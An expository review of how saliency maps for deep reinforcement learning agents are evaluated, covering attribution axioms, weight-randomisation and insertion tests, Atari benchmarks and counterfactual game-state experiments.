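The drop in Q-value that Iyer and colleagues use is the easiest to check. In terms of the characteristic function, the score of feature $i$ is

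$$u(\text{all}) - u(\text{all except } i)$$

If $i$ has no effect in any combination, the two terms are equal and the score is zero. If $i$ and $j$ have the same effect in every combination, removing either leaves the same output, so their scores are equal. The formula contains only a subtraction, so a mix of two agents gets the same mix of their scores. Covert and colleagues confirm that removing features individually satisfies these three axioms but not efficiency, which the Shapley value also satisfies. Linearity needs a qualification for agents, because the method explains the action with the highest Q-value, and a mix of two agents may prefer a different action from either of them.

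If the features are the blurred regions, the blurring method satisfies symmetry and nullity, because regions that change the outputs equally get equal scores and regions that don't change them get zero. Nullity fails if the features are single pixels, because the blur also affects neighbouring pixels, so a pixel that the network doesn't use can score highly if it is five pixels from the ball.

Because the method scores a feature by half the squared change in value, it violates the other two Shapley axioms, efficiency and linearity. If removing the only feature lowers the value by 0.3, efficiency requires a score of 0.3, but the method gives 0.045. Linearity requires that an agent whose value is the average of two other agents' values also get the average of their scores. If blurring a region raises one agent's value by 1 and lowers the other's by 1, each gets a score of 0.5, but the averaged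 agent's value doesn't change, so it gets a score of zero instead of 0.5.

SARFA also gives a feature a score of zero when removing it changes no Q-value, and gives two features equal scores when removing either one has the same results. It fails linearity because multiplying the Q-values by 10 in the reward example did not multiply the scores by 10. It fails efficiency even with a single feature, because the softmax value fell by 0.243 but the score was 0.39.

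Computing a gradient doesn't remove any part of the input, so symmetry and nullity have to be defined in terms of the network's function. Nullity holds because the derivative is zero for any pixel the function does not depend on. Symmetry holds because two pixels have equal derivatives if swapping them never changes the output and both have the same brightness. Derivatives are also linear, but Wang and colleagues take their absolute values, which are not. For example, derivatives of 3 and −3 average to 0, while their absolute values average to 3. Efficiency fails in the braking example, where both derivatives were zero.

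All the methods satisfy implementation invariance because they use only the outputs or their derivatives, and the function a network computes determines both. Puri and colleagues call perturbation methods "implementation invariant by definition". The axiom requires identical maps only for networks that give the same outputs on all inputs, including altered ones. Two networks that agree on every real frame but respond differently to blurred ones could therefore have different maps without violating it.

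### How far the charge applies

Beechey and colleagues are right that gradient maps, blurring and SARFA do not satisfy all the Shapley guarantees, since all three fail efficiency and linearity. The drop in Q-value, which they do not name in this passage, fails only efficiency.

Beechey and colleagues' example of what goes wrong is less convincing. They write that some methods "can produce inconsistent attributions across models with identical outputs", citing Sundararajan and colleagues, but do not specify which methods. Sundararajan and colleagues make this criticism of LRP and DeepLIFT, a related method that compares each unit's activity with its activity on a reference input. They state that gradients do not have this problem. The example therefore does not apply to any of the three methods that Beechey and colleagues name, unless "outputs" means the agent's actions.

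LRP does have the fault. Suppose a network sets the brake pressure to $r + b$, where $r$ and $b$ are now the brightness of the red light and the brake lights. One version of the network adds the two. The other computes $r + 2b$ and $b$ in separate units, then subtracts the second from the first. Brightness is never negative, so the two versions always give the same output. With $r = b = 1$, both give a pressure of 2.

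The LRP rule that counts only positive contributions gives each light a relevance of 1 in the first version. In the second version, only the unit for $r + 2b$ contributes positively, so it receives all the relevance and divides it 1 to 2, giving the red light 0.67 and the brake lights 1.33. The gradient is 1 for each light in both versions. Sarpong and Commey list LRP as implementation invariant for its standard rules, but the rule used here is a common one and it violates that axiom in this example.

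Beechey and colleagues' criticism is fairest against the blurring method if they mean the agent's behaviour, because two agents with the same policy can get different maps. SARFA's dependence on the unit of reward is a better objection to it than the one they give. The more serious problem with gradient maps is that a feature can matter even when the derivative with respect to it is zero.

How much a missing axiom matters also depends on how people use the scores. A statement such as "the red light accounts for 40% of the decision" requires efficiency, and none of the four heuristic methods can support it. Someone who only wants to know how removing one object changes the Q-value can read the answer directly from the drop in Q-value.

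### Guarantees that Shapley values lack too

If faithfulness means predicting the effects of interventions, the drop in Q-value is guaranteed to predict without error the effect of removing any single object, because it measures that effect. It does not reliably predict the effect of removing two objects at once.

Shapley values account for combinations of inputs, but their axioms do not limit the error when the scores of the uncovered inputs are added up to predict the agent's output. When either of two lights is enough to make the agent brake, each gets a score of 0.5. If one is covered, the predicted output is 0.5, but the real output is 1. With ten interchangeable signals, each would get 0.1, so the predicted output with nine covered would be 0.1, although the agent would still brake.

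In *Trade-off Between Efficiency and Consistency for Removal-based Explanations*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2022) measure this kind of failure as interpretation error, an average distance between the network's output and the explanation's prediction over many altered inputs. They prove that a simple explanation cannot in general both match the output exactly in the current state and use one formula for every combination of features.

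The two lights show the conflict. There are four combinations, and the Shapley scores are exactly right for two of them and wrong by 0.5 for the other two, a root mean square error of 0.35. The best formula that just adds up one term per light has an error of 0.25:

| Visible lights | Real output | Sum of Shapley scores | Best additive formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
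| One | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1.25 |

The formula with the smaller error predicts 1.25 for the current state, but the real output is 1, so the formula violates efficiency. Adding a term for the pair of lights would remove the error but make the explanation more complicated.

Zhang and colleagues also use an algorithm called Harmonica, which has a proven error limit. The user chooses a list of terms, such as all single features and all pairs, and the algorithm estimates their coefficients from randomly altered inputs. The proof applies only if a limited combination of those terms closely describes the network, so someone has to check this for each agent before relying on the guarantee. If an agent's decision depends on five objects at once, a list of single features and pairs may not meet this condition.

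For some questions, satisfying the axioms does not help. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider a user who has only the scores and wants to know, for example, whether increasing a feature would increase the output. They prove that if a method satisfies efficiency and a form of linearity, the user cannot be sure of doing better than random guessing across all sufficiently flexible models. The result covers both SHAP and integrated gradients.

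For example, suppose two agents each brake based on one sensor reading, and both have a braking output of 0 at the baseline reading of 0 and 1 at the current reading of 1. With only one input, efficiency requires its score to be 1. The first agent's output rises steadily between these points, so a slightly higher reading means harder braking. The second agent's output rises to 2 and is falling again by the time the reading reaches 1, so a slightly higher reading means weaker braking. Both agents get the same score, but the signed gradient distinguishes them because it measures the slope at the current reading. The theorem concerns the worst case over models, but Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in experiments on eight datasets. They recommend querying the model repeatedly about the specific question.

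Some desirable properties also cannot all hold at once. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear, meaning that they carry nearly the same information. If red lights and brake lights almost always appear together, one training run may produce an agent that relies on red lights, and another may produce an equally good agent that relies on brake lights. A ranking that is faithful to both agents has to either change between them or leave the two features unranked, so it is either unstable or incomplete.

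Shapley values cannot distinguish a driving agent that brakes for either light from one that brakes only for both, because each light gets a value of 0.5 in both cases. A proof of sufficiency would distinguish them by showing that the red light alone is enough to make the first agent brake, while the second needs both lights. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* describes current techniques for explaining deep reinforcement learning agents as heuristic because they do not provide formally correct explanations of this kind, and by that standard Shapley values are heuristic too.

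## Whether the maps reflect the network's computation

Satisfying every axiom in the last section is neither necessary nor sufficient for a method to pick out the right pixels, so researchers also test the maps by experiment, usually in one of two ways. They scramble the network's weights and check whether the map changes, or they reveal or remove the highest-scoring pixels and measure how the output changes.

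### Scrambling the weights

The first test, from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), replaces a network's learned weights with random numbers, one layer at a time. It starts at the output layer and works back to the input, leaving each layer randomised and drawing a new map after each step. If the map barely changes, it cannot depend much on what those layers had learned.

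Adebayo and colleagues found that some methods produced maps that depended on neither the model nor its training data. They compared these maps to edge detection, which traces the outlines in a picture without a model. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed their tests, but the maps from guided backpropagation hardly changed when the network's upper layers were randomized. This is a reason for caution about the Seaquest maps of Rosynski and colleagues, who got their clearest results from guided backpropagation.

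Some methods multiply each pixel's derivative by its brightness, which can leave a map looking much the same after the network's weights are randomised. In many Atari games the background is black, with a brightness of zero, so the product is zero there whatever the weights are. A network with random weights would still produce a neat map of the ball and paddles. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the same effect on a photograph of a bird, whose outline stays visible in the map throughout the randomisation.

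The textbook also stresses that passing is necessary but not sufficient. A method that turned the weights into meaningless noise would pass, because new weights would give new noise. Judging whether two maps are similar can also be difficult. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) points out that for some of the methods Adebayo and colleagues tested, a similarity measure distinguished maps that looked much the same to the eye.

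### Revealing and removing pixels

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko proposed the insertion and deletion tests in *RISE* (2018) because they wanted a measure that did not depend on people's views about which parts of an image should matter to a network. Insertion starts from a fully covered image and uncovers the pixels from most to least salient, while deletion starts from the real image and covers them in the same order.

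Suppose a Breakout frame has four regions, and the network's output is 0.2 for the covered frame and 1 for the real one. One map ranks the ball first, then the paddle, the bricks and the score display. Uncovering the regions in that order gives outputs of 0.7, 0.9, 1 and 1. A second map ranks them in reverse, which gives 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 1. The first map does better because the area under its curve is 0.80, compared with 0.40 for the second. In deletion, the output falls quickly for a good map, so a smaller area is better.

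Researchers disagree about which test to prefer, and there is a reasonable objection to each. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) favours deletion because its first steps stay close to the real image, whereas insertion begins with something like a black screen. Huber and colleagues used only insertion in their benchmark of Atari agents because they felt that deletion was too similar to how perturbation methods create their maps.

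### Five methods on four Atari games

Huber and colleagues trained deep Q-networks on Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout. The agents played Breakout and Space Invaders very well and the other two games badly. The benchmark compares the blurring method and SARFA with three general-purpose methods:

- Occlusion slides a small square of one colour across the frame and records how far the Q-value of the chosen action falls.
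- LIME divides the frame into superpixels, which are groups of similar neighbouring pixels. It blacks out many random combinations of them and fits a linear formula that predicts the Q-value from the superpixels still visible. The coefficients are the scores.
- RISE multiplies the frame by many random masks. A pixel's score is essentially the average Q-value over the masks that leave it visible.

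Unlike occlusion, LIME and RISE hide regions in combination, so they can detect features that substitute for each other. Suppose a driving agent brakes for either a red light or brake lights, and RISE hides each feature independently half the time. The agent brakes in 75% of all cases and in every case where the red light is visible, so RISE gives the red light a score of 1 and an irrelevant billboard 0.75.

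Huber and colleagues tried 4,918 combinations of settings across these methods. They scored each combination by insertion on ten varied game states, and kept the best that took no more than about three seconds per map. Small changes in settings had a large effect on the scores. On their standardised scale, the blurring method scored 3.08 with a radius of 2 pixels, −3.94 with 7 and 0.68 with 9. Occlusion scored 6.76 with single black pixels and 2.33 with squares two pixels wide, but the single pixels took 11 seconds per map, so the benchmark used the squares.

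Choosing settings by insertion score gives every method a good chance in the insertion test that follows. A high score on that test is therefore partly a result of the tuning, and a low score is less likely to be due to poor settings.

### What the weight test found

Huber and colleagues ran the randomisation test on 1,000 states from each game. Most of the methods depended on the learned weights about as much as the best gradient methods in earlier studies. LIME's maps stayed similar after randomisation on the one similarity measure, out of three, that compares edges. This is probably harmless, because LIME divides a given frame into the same superpixels every time, so the borders between them stay in place even when the scores change.

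The blurring method's weak dependence on the output layer was a more serious problem. To find the cause, Huber and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time. Replacing the blur with black circles made little difference. Scoring only the chosen action, as occlusion does, greatly increased the dependence on the weights.

A short calculation suggests why. Let $\Delta h$ be the change that blurring a region makes to the last hidden layer, and let $W$ be the output layer's weights. The blurring method's score is $\tfrac12\|W\Delta h\|^2$. If the $n$ rows of $W$, one per action, contain independent random weights with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, the expected score is

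$$\tfrac12\, n\,\sigma^2\,\|\Delta h\|^2$$

Regions whose perturbation strongly changes the hidden layer tend to keep high scores even when the output layer is random. The signed change in one action's Q-value is $w\cdot\Delta h$, where $w$ is that action's row of output weights and $\Delta h$ is the change in the hidden layer. When the weights are random, this signed change has an expected value of zero, and its sign depends on the particular weights drawn.

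This fault is easy to repair, and the original maps can still show which regions the hidden layers respond to. That may be why they revealed the hint pixels in the test by Greydanus and colleagues. But they are poor evidence about why the agent chose one action over another, because it is the output layer that turns hidden activity into a preference among actions.

### What the insertion test found

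Huber and colleagues ran four versions of the insertion test on 1,000 states per game. They covered the frame either with black or with random noise, and they measured either the Q-value of the chosen action or its advantage over the average action. They divided each Q-value by its level in the real frame. These are the mean areas for Ms. Pac-Man, where higher is better:

| Map | Q-value, black | Q-value, noise | Advantage, black | Advantage, noise |
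| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Occlusion with black | 3.08 | 0.54 | 1.23 | −0.52 |
| Occlusion with grey | 0.32 | 2.98 | −0.13 | 0.44 |
| SARFA with black | 0.83 | 0.76 | 1.70 | −0.74 |
| SARFA with blur | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 1.12 |
| Blurring method | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.15 | −0.03 |
| RISE | 1.01 | 1.10 | 0.21 | −0.01 |
| Random scores | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.06 | −0.22 |

With black covering, occlusion ranked best when the test measured the Q-value, and SARFA ranked best when it measured the advantage. This agrees with how the methods work, since SARFA, unlike occlusion, cancels changes that all actions share.

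The ranking depends even more on what the test uses to cover pixels. Occlusion with black squares did best when the test also used black, but did worse than random scores when the test used noise. Huber and colleagues then ran occlusion again with grey squares, and the result reversed. Greydanus and colleagues had chosen blur partly to avoid depending on a colour in this way, but SARFA with blur did well when the test used noise and poorly when it used black.

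In the main comparison, which did not include the grey and blurred versions, random scores did slightly better than every method on the advantage with noise, with 0.40 against 0.38 in Frostbite and 0.89 against 0.87 in Space Invaders. These gaps are smaller than the uncertainty in the averages. Results for single states had standard deviations of about 1.2 in Frostbite and 4 in Space Invaders, so the averages over 1,000 states are uncertain by at least 0.04 and 0.1. It is fair to conclude that the methods did no better than chance there. Changing the covering clearly helped in Frostbite, where SARFA with blur reached 0.73. In Space Invaders the best new result was 1.04, which is too close to 0.89 to show whether the change helped.

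Breakout was an exception to the pattern. LIME did best on most measures in that game, although results also varied most from state to state. RISE came closest to working under all the conditions, but it did considerably worse than occlusion or SARFA when their settings suited the particular test.

Huber and colleagues conclude that each method measures a specific kind of relevance, and that none shows which region was most relevant to a decision in general. In Ms. Pac-Man, painting a region black more or less deletes the objects in it, so SARFA with black shows which objects' presence mattered to the choice of action. Occlusion with black shows which objects' presence mattered to the agent's estimate of the state. They advise researchers to decide first what they want to learn and which kind of perturbation is meaningful in their application, and then to search the settings systematically.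 Tuning them by hand until the maps look reasonable may produce convincing maps that do not match the agent's reasoning.

This is good advice, but an insertion score can guide the search only if a high score is a sign of faithfulness. The dependence on colour is a reason to doubt that.

### Frames the agent has never met

An agent learns from real game screens, so its training does not constrain its output for a frame of Ms. Pac-Man with a grey square in the maze or with 90% of its pixels replaced by noise. If the output changes, the cause may be the missing information or that the frame is unlike any the agent was trained on.

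The benchmark contains signs of this. Huber and colleagues report that their agents sometimes gave a fully covered frame a higher value than the real one. The average area of 3.08 for black occlusion is another sign. Every Q-value curve ends at 1, the level of the real frame. If the horizontal axis runs from 0 to 1, as the size of the results suggests, an area this large requires many partly covered frames to have much higher Q-values than the real frame. This counts as success in the test, but a network whose estimate triples when half the screen is covered is unlikely to be recovering its original computation.

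A perturbation method and an insertion test can also share the same error. Suppose a network responds badly to a black gap in a maze wall, which never occurs in the game:

1. A black square over part of the wall lowers the Q-value, so the occlusion map marks the wall as important.
2. The insertion test starts from a black screen and uncovers the wall first.
3. Uncovering it closes the gaps, the Q-value rises quickly, and the map gets a high score.

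The map and the test agree, but both may have measured only the network's response to gaps. This would also explain why maps made by blacking out parts of the input do well in tests that do the same. The benchmark cannot distinguish this from a more favourable explanation, that black and noise remove different information and each map is accurate for its own kind of removal.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes perturbation methods as unfaithful because their altered inputs lie outside the training distribution, and gradient methods as unfaithful because they measure only the effects of tiny input changes.

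Work on image classifiers offers several remedies. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, describes two. Hooker and colleagues remove the highest-scoring pixels from the training images and train a new classifier on the result. Because the new classifier was trained on images with such gaps, a drop in accuracy means that the removed pixels carried useful information. Several attribution methods did little better than random rankings in this test. A later method, ROAD, fills the gaps with values that fit the surrounding image. *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (2024) proposes a third remedy, which changes every pixel slightly instead of a few pixels heavily.

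None of these transfers perfectly to agents. Retraining an agent on masked frames produces a different agent, which may have learned to play differently, so the result is weak evidence about the original. Small changes stay close to real frames but do not show what would happen if an object were absent. With a game, however, researchers can often avoid the problem by changing the game's state and rendering a normal screen from it.

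### Planted triggers in image classifiers

Another way to test maps is to plant a feature that the network is known to use. Casper and colleagues did this in 2023 with image classifiers, not agents. They gave a network a trojan, a hidden rule that makes it answer in a set way whenever an image contains a certain small trigger. A map for such an image should highlight the trigger. For 16 attribution methods, Casper and colleagues measured the average distance between each map and the trigger's true outline, then compared these distances with those for a simple edge detector and a blank map.

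Most methods beat the edge detector most of the time. But only occlusion, the oldest and simplest of the perturbation methods, consistently beat the blank map, which highlights nothing. The other 15 methods almost always did worse than the blank map.

This measure heavily penalizes faint background scores. If the trigger covers 1% of the image, a blank map is wrong by 1 on 1% of the pixels, an average error of 0.01. A map that marks the whole trigger perfectly but gives every other pixel a score of 0.02 has an average error of about 0.02, twice as large, even though anyone looking at it would find the trigger at once. Still, a blank map is easy to beat, since marking a single correct pixel and nothing else would give a lower error. The test is therefore good evidence that most maps contain a lot of misplaced saliency, but weaker evidence that they fail to reveal the trigger.

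Huber and colleagues doubt that planted features can work as well for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning has no fixed dataset to alter, and it is unclear how an agent's long-term decisions should respond to an artificial cue. Greydanus and colleagues avoided both problems in their hint-pixel test by training agents to imitate an expert, so their result may not carry over to agents that learn from rewards.

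### Newer benchmarks on agents

More recent comparisons have not produced a stable ranking. In *XRL-Bench*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024) compared the blurring method and SARFA with integrated gradients and two SHAP-based methods on deep Q-networks. One of their tests sets the least important pixels to zero and measures how often the agent's action stays the same. In Breakout, integrated gradients and the SHAP-based methods scored between 0.63 and 0.66, while the blurring method scored 0.39 and SARFA 0.27. In Pong, all five scored between 0.15 and 0.17.

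Xiong and colleagues conclude that gradient-based methods, in which they include SHAP-based ones, are clearly more faithful than perturbation methods. Two features of their benchmark favour the gradient-based group. Some of the tests add a small amount of noise to the pixels, and the effect of such small changes is close to what a gradient measures. The benchmark also ranks features once by signed score and once by absolute size, then keeps the better result. This helps only methods that produce negative scores, and Xiong and colleagues treat blurring and SARFA as producing only positive ones.

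Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, tested six methods in six environments, including their own, VisionMask, which trains a second network to draw the maps. Their accuracy measure dims each pixel according to its saliency and checks whether the agent still chooses the same action. All figures are percentages, and lower is better only for deletion:

| Method | Accuracy, Super Mario Bros | Accuracy, highway driving | Deletion, Seaquest | Insertion, Seaquest |
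| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LIME | 78.7 | 77.8 | 14.3 | 21.4 |
| RISE | 80.5 | 82.5 | 8.1 | 29.0 |
| Blurring method | 16.9 | 92.7 | 14.4 | 7.9 |
| SARFA | 16.9 | 97.6 | 7.6 | 8.7 |
| VisionMask | 95.9 | 98.1 | 6.4 | 34.3 |

The blurring method and SARFA score far below LIME and RISE in Super Mario Bros but above them in highway driving. In Seaquest, SARFA ranks second to VisionMask on deletion but near the bottom on insertion, for the same agent and the same maps. VisionMask leads throughout this table, but its training directly rewards maps that preserve the agent's action, so its high accuracy is expected. A map that marks every pixel as fully important would also score 100% on accuracy, because it leaves the frame unchanged. RISE's maps come close to this because they highlight almost the whole screen.

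Zuo and colleagues also trained VisionMask with different values for the hidden pixels. In Super Mario Bros, the game's background colour gave the best insertion score, 67.5% against 51.7% for black, while black gave the best deletion score. So the sensitivity Huber and colleagues found also affects a method that learns its maps.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) examines how measures of faithfulness conflict. Some measures test whether a map's scores predict the size of changes in the output, while others test only whether the top few features are the right ones, so a map can do well on one kind and badly on the other.

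In *Two Black Boxes, One Solver*, Afifi (2026) applied both standard tests to policies that plan delivery routes. For one type of network, plain gradients assigned about 60% of the importance to vehicle capacity and customer demand, while integrated gradients assigned the largest share, over 40%, to time windows. The two methods would therefore give a dispatcher different explanations of which constraint drove a decision. Afifi also found that the weight test's result depended on the policy's architecture, so a method that passes on one agent still needs to be tested on others.

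Researchers are also building systems for which the correct explanation is known. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, rebuilt the Atari console so that gradients can pass through it and be checked against the machine's known wiring. In Space Invaders, the ordinary gradient from the joystick to the screen was zero everywhere, even though the joystick moves the cannon. So far this work tests explanations of the console, not of a trained agent.

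*Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing explanation methods by how much they help repair a faulty agent, instead of scoring the maps themselves. A language model that writes code would receive a deliberately broken agent and one explanation method, and the benchmark would measure how well the repaired agent performs. One proposed fault is a temperature sensor in a data centre that reads 5°C too high. The model would also attempt each repair without any explanation method, as a baseline. The benchmark has no results yet, and it would measure whether a map is useful for repairs, not whether it is faithful. An unfaithful map might help by luck, and a faithful one might not help.

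## Whether the maps support claims about an agent's strategy

A faithful map shows which parts of one frame the network's output depends on. The claim that "the agent aims at tunnels" goes much further. It implies that the network distinguishes tunnels from other gaps in the wall, steers the ball towards them, and would do so in frames nobody has looked at.

Agents with very different strategies can have the same saliency map. Suppose filling a hole in Breakout's wall with bricks lowers the critic's value estimate from 5 to 4. This could happen with an agent that steers the ball into holes, or with one that merely returns the ball but whose critic has learned that a hole in that place usually comes shortly before a run of points. An accurate map of the critic would be equally bright over the hole for both agents. To tell them apart, someone has to change the game and watch where the ball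 goes.

### Forty-six published claims

Atrey and colleagues looked at how often researchers take the step from map to strategy, and how often they test it. They searched 90 papers that cited one of four kinds of saliency map, and found 11 that used maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour. These contain 46 claims:

| Kind of map | Claims | With an explanation of behaviour | With further experimental evidence |
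| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 21 | 19 | 0 |
| Perturbation (mainly blurring) | 11 | 9 | 1 |
| Object | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Attention | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 46 | 40 | 3 |

In all 46 claims, researchers treated a bright region as the thing the agent was focusing on. In most, they also explained what the agent was doing. In the driving game Enduro, for example, the bright region moved from the cars to the countdown near the end of a race, and the researchers wrote that the agent "celebrates in advance".

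Simple tests were enough for the three claims that researchers tested. Annasamy and Sycara suspected that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its routes, so they placed an extra pellet beside a familiar path, and the agent went past without eating it. They also turned a formation of enemies in Space Invaders upside down, and the agent kept shooting from the left edge as before and failed to clear them. Rupprecht and colleagues suspected that a Seaquest agent had not learned to surface for air, so they let it play several more games, and it mostly died of suffocation.

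The figure of 3 in 46, or 7%, depends heavily on one paper, by Yang and colleagues, which made 17 of the claims and tested none. Two of the 11 papers, or 18%, tested a claim. The survey also lists no experiment for Mott and colleagues, although their experiment of pasting fish into Seaquest bears on their claim that attention goes to objects that matter in the game. Even so, most of the published explanations were untested.

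Some of them could not be checked as written. Atrey and colleagues give the example of a diver in Seaquest that the agent supposedly "misunderstood as an enemy". No experiment could establish a misunderstanding, but a plainer version of the claim would be testable: if the agent treats divers as enemies, it should fire equally often when an enemy takes the diver's place. They recommend writing every claim in a form that makes such tests possible:

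> {concepts} are salient ⟹ the agent has learned {a representation}, resulting in {a behaviour}

In the tunnel example, the salience of the bricks is taken to show that the agent has learned to identify a partly complete tunnel and so moves the paddle to hit the ball towards it. The map is evidence only that the bricks are salient.

### Changing the game instead of the picture

To test the rest, Atrey and colleagues start from a diagram of what causes what:

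game state → pixels → network → logits → action → next game state

The game's internal state records every position, every remaining brick and the score. The game draws the screen from this state, and the agent receives only the screen. Saliency methods alter the pixels after the game has drawn them. If a method blurs the ball, the ball still has an exact position in the game state, so the blurred picture is one the game would never draw. A researcher who wants to know how the agent responds to tunnels through the bricks should instead change the game state and let the game draw the new screen.

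They distinguish three kinds of change:

| Kind of change | Changes the pixels | Changes the game state | Changes the concept under study | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distortion | Yes | No | No | Adding noise to the image |
| Semantics-preserving | Yes | Yes | No | Mirroring the screen |
| Fat-hand | Yes | Yes | Yes | Moving the player somewhere else |

The term "fat-hand" comes from causality research and describes an intervention that changes more than intended. Most saliency methods produce distortions, but masking whole objects can come closer to a real change in the game.

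Changing one concept while leaving everything else alone, for example by filling in the tunnel, is often the most direct test of a causal claim. The table does not include this test, but two of the three case studies that follow do something like it.

Atrey and colleagues used ToyBox, a set of reimplemented Atari games in which researchers can set any part of the game state. They trained actor-critic agents on Breakout and Amidar, and measured an object's saliency as the average saliency within a box around it. The agents had no memory layer, so memory of earlier frames cannot explain the results.

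### Moving the tunnel in Breakout

In an ordinary frame of Breakout, the saliency map was bright around the tunnel. Atrey and colleagues reasoned that if the agent had learned to recognise tunnels, the bright region should follow the tunnel when the wall moves sideways. But the tunnel became less salient when they shifted the bricks left and more salient when they shifted them right. Because the paddle was on the right, they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left. The original pattern did not appear on the other side when they mirrored the bricks alone or when they mirrored the bricks, ball and paddle together.

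The saliency therefore depended on the tunnel's absolute position, not just on its presence or its position relative to the ball and paddle. This is good evidence against the claim that the agent has a general concept of a tunnel, but weaker evidence against the claim that it aims at tunnels on the side where it usually digs. An agent that always digs on the same side may aim well at a tunnel there and fail to use one elsewhere, because nothing in its training requires it to treat left and right alike.

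The test also examines only the saliency map, although the claim is partly that the agent aims the ball at the tunnel. Comparing how often the ball enters the moved tunnel with how often it reaches the same place when there is no tunnel would test this directly.

### Changing the score in Amidar

In Amidar, which resembles Pac-Man, the player has to cover a network of passages while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player. Atrey and colleagues proposed that the agent used the score as a guide, since the game is deterministic and a given score might always call for the same move.

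They changed only the displayed score, in four ways, and ran each version 50 times for 1,000 steps. All four changes reduced the agent's reward to some degree, typically because it died earlier, but the saliency of the score stayed close to its usual pattern. The table gives the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency, with three kinds of map:

| Displayed score | Object masking | Blurring | Gradient |
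| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | −0.10 | Not reported |
| Random number every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | −0.02 | 0.281 |
| Same number all game | 0.041 | −0.02 | 0.286 |
| Counts down from 3,000 | 0.119 | −0.09 | 0.261 |

The paper's text describes all but one of the correlations for object masking as insignificant, but in its table only the correlation for the unchanging score is insignificant (p = 0.20). The p-values match those for 1,000 independent observations, but successive steps of a game are not independent, so the p-values make the evidence look stronger than it is. The size of the correlations matters more, and even a correlation of 0.274 means that saliency accounts for only about 7.5% of the variation in reward.

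This case supports the maps more than it first appears to. They highlighted the score, and altering the score reduced the agent's reward, so they had correctly identified something the agent depended on. The drop in reward is also consistent with the agent using the score as a guide.

The maps did not show how the agent used the score, or when using it would lead to mistakes. Suppose hiding the score changes the logit for "turn left" by 0.5, whether the display reads 40 or 140. The score would be equally bright on both maps. But if the agent has learned to turn left at 140, falsely displaying 140 could make it turn into an enemy.

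### Moving the enemies in Amidar

While watching the maps, Atrey and colleagues had the impression that enemies became more salient as they approached the player. That would suggest an agent that has learned to notice nearby enemies and avoid them. They first measured the correlation between distance and object saliency over 1,000 frames of ordinary play, then moved the enemies closer and farther away:

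| Enemy | Correlation in ordinary play | p | Correlation when moved | p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −0.036 | 0.26 | −0.001 | 0.97 |
| 2 | −0.030 | 0.35 | 0.039 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.119 | 0.0002 | −0.022 | 0.79 |
| 4 | −0.275 | Below 0.0001 | −0.028 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.047 | 0.13 | −0.063 | 0.47 |

(For enemy 2 the paper prints −0.298, but over 1,000 frames only a correlation of about −0.030 fits a p-value of 0.35.)

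In ordinary play, two of the five enemies showed small but significant correlations between distance and salience, in opposite directions. Enemy 4 was more salient when it was close, and enemy 3 when it was far away. The paper's conclusion that there was clearly no correlation is therefore too strong, but the results still contradict the impression from watching the maps that closer enemies are generally more salient.

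Moving the enemies had no significant effect on object saliency. However, the p-values imply only about 110 to 150 measurements for each of enemies 2 to 5, so a correlation has to reach about 0.17 to be significant. The experiment would probably have detected an effect as large as enemy 4's, but could easily have missed one the size of enemy 3's.

For the blurring method, by contrast, all five correlations in ordinary play were negative, as the hypothesis predicts, and significant, ranging from −0.19 to −0.32. The paper nonetheless reports no correlation for these maps. The correlations may arise because blurring an enemy beside the player also blurs the player, who is almost always salient. But the same overlap should have occurred when the researchers moved the enemies, and then only enemy 1 showed a significant correlation (−0.126, p = 0.01). Something else that changes during the game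 may affect both distance and saliency.

Atrey and colleagues conclude from the survey and the case studies that saliency maps are an exploratory tool, not an explanatory one. A map can suggest a hypothesis about an agent, but testing it requires an experiment. The case studies show that a plausible hypothesis can fail, which is enough to make the many untested claims in the survey unreliable. But three cases on two games, chosen by the researchers, cannot show how often such hypotheses are wrong.

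### A faulty map or a faulty reading

In their benchmark paper, Huber and colleagues reply that a failed hypothesis does not necessarily count against the map. The map may misrepresent the agent's reasoning, or someone may have misread an accurate map. They also object that people had to inspect the maps by hand to form and check the hypotheses, which takes a lot of effort.

The objection is right, and the two explanations call for different remedies. A faulty map needs a better method, while a faulty reading needs a more careful reader. The Breakout experiment could separate them with one more step: fill the tunnel with bricks in the game state, let the game draw the screen, and measure how much the network's output changes. The original map was bright over the tunnel in its usual place and less so after a shift to the left. The possible results would mean:

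| Filling the usual tunnel | Filling the shifted tunnel | Conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Large change in output | Small change | Both maps were right, and the claim about all tunnels was too general |
| Large change | Large change | The map of the shifted tunnel was wrong |
| Small change | Small change | The map of the usual tunnel was wrong |

In the Amidar score experiment, the agent played worse, which suggests that the map was broadly right. The enemy experiment is harder to assess because Atrey and colleagues compared enemy distance with saliency but not with the agent's actions. If the agent turns away from nearby enemies and the map does not change, the map leaves out something that affects the agent's behavior. If the agent ignores nearby enemies, the map was right, and whoever saw a pattern in it was mistaken.

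### Predicting behaviour from the maps

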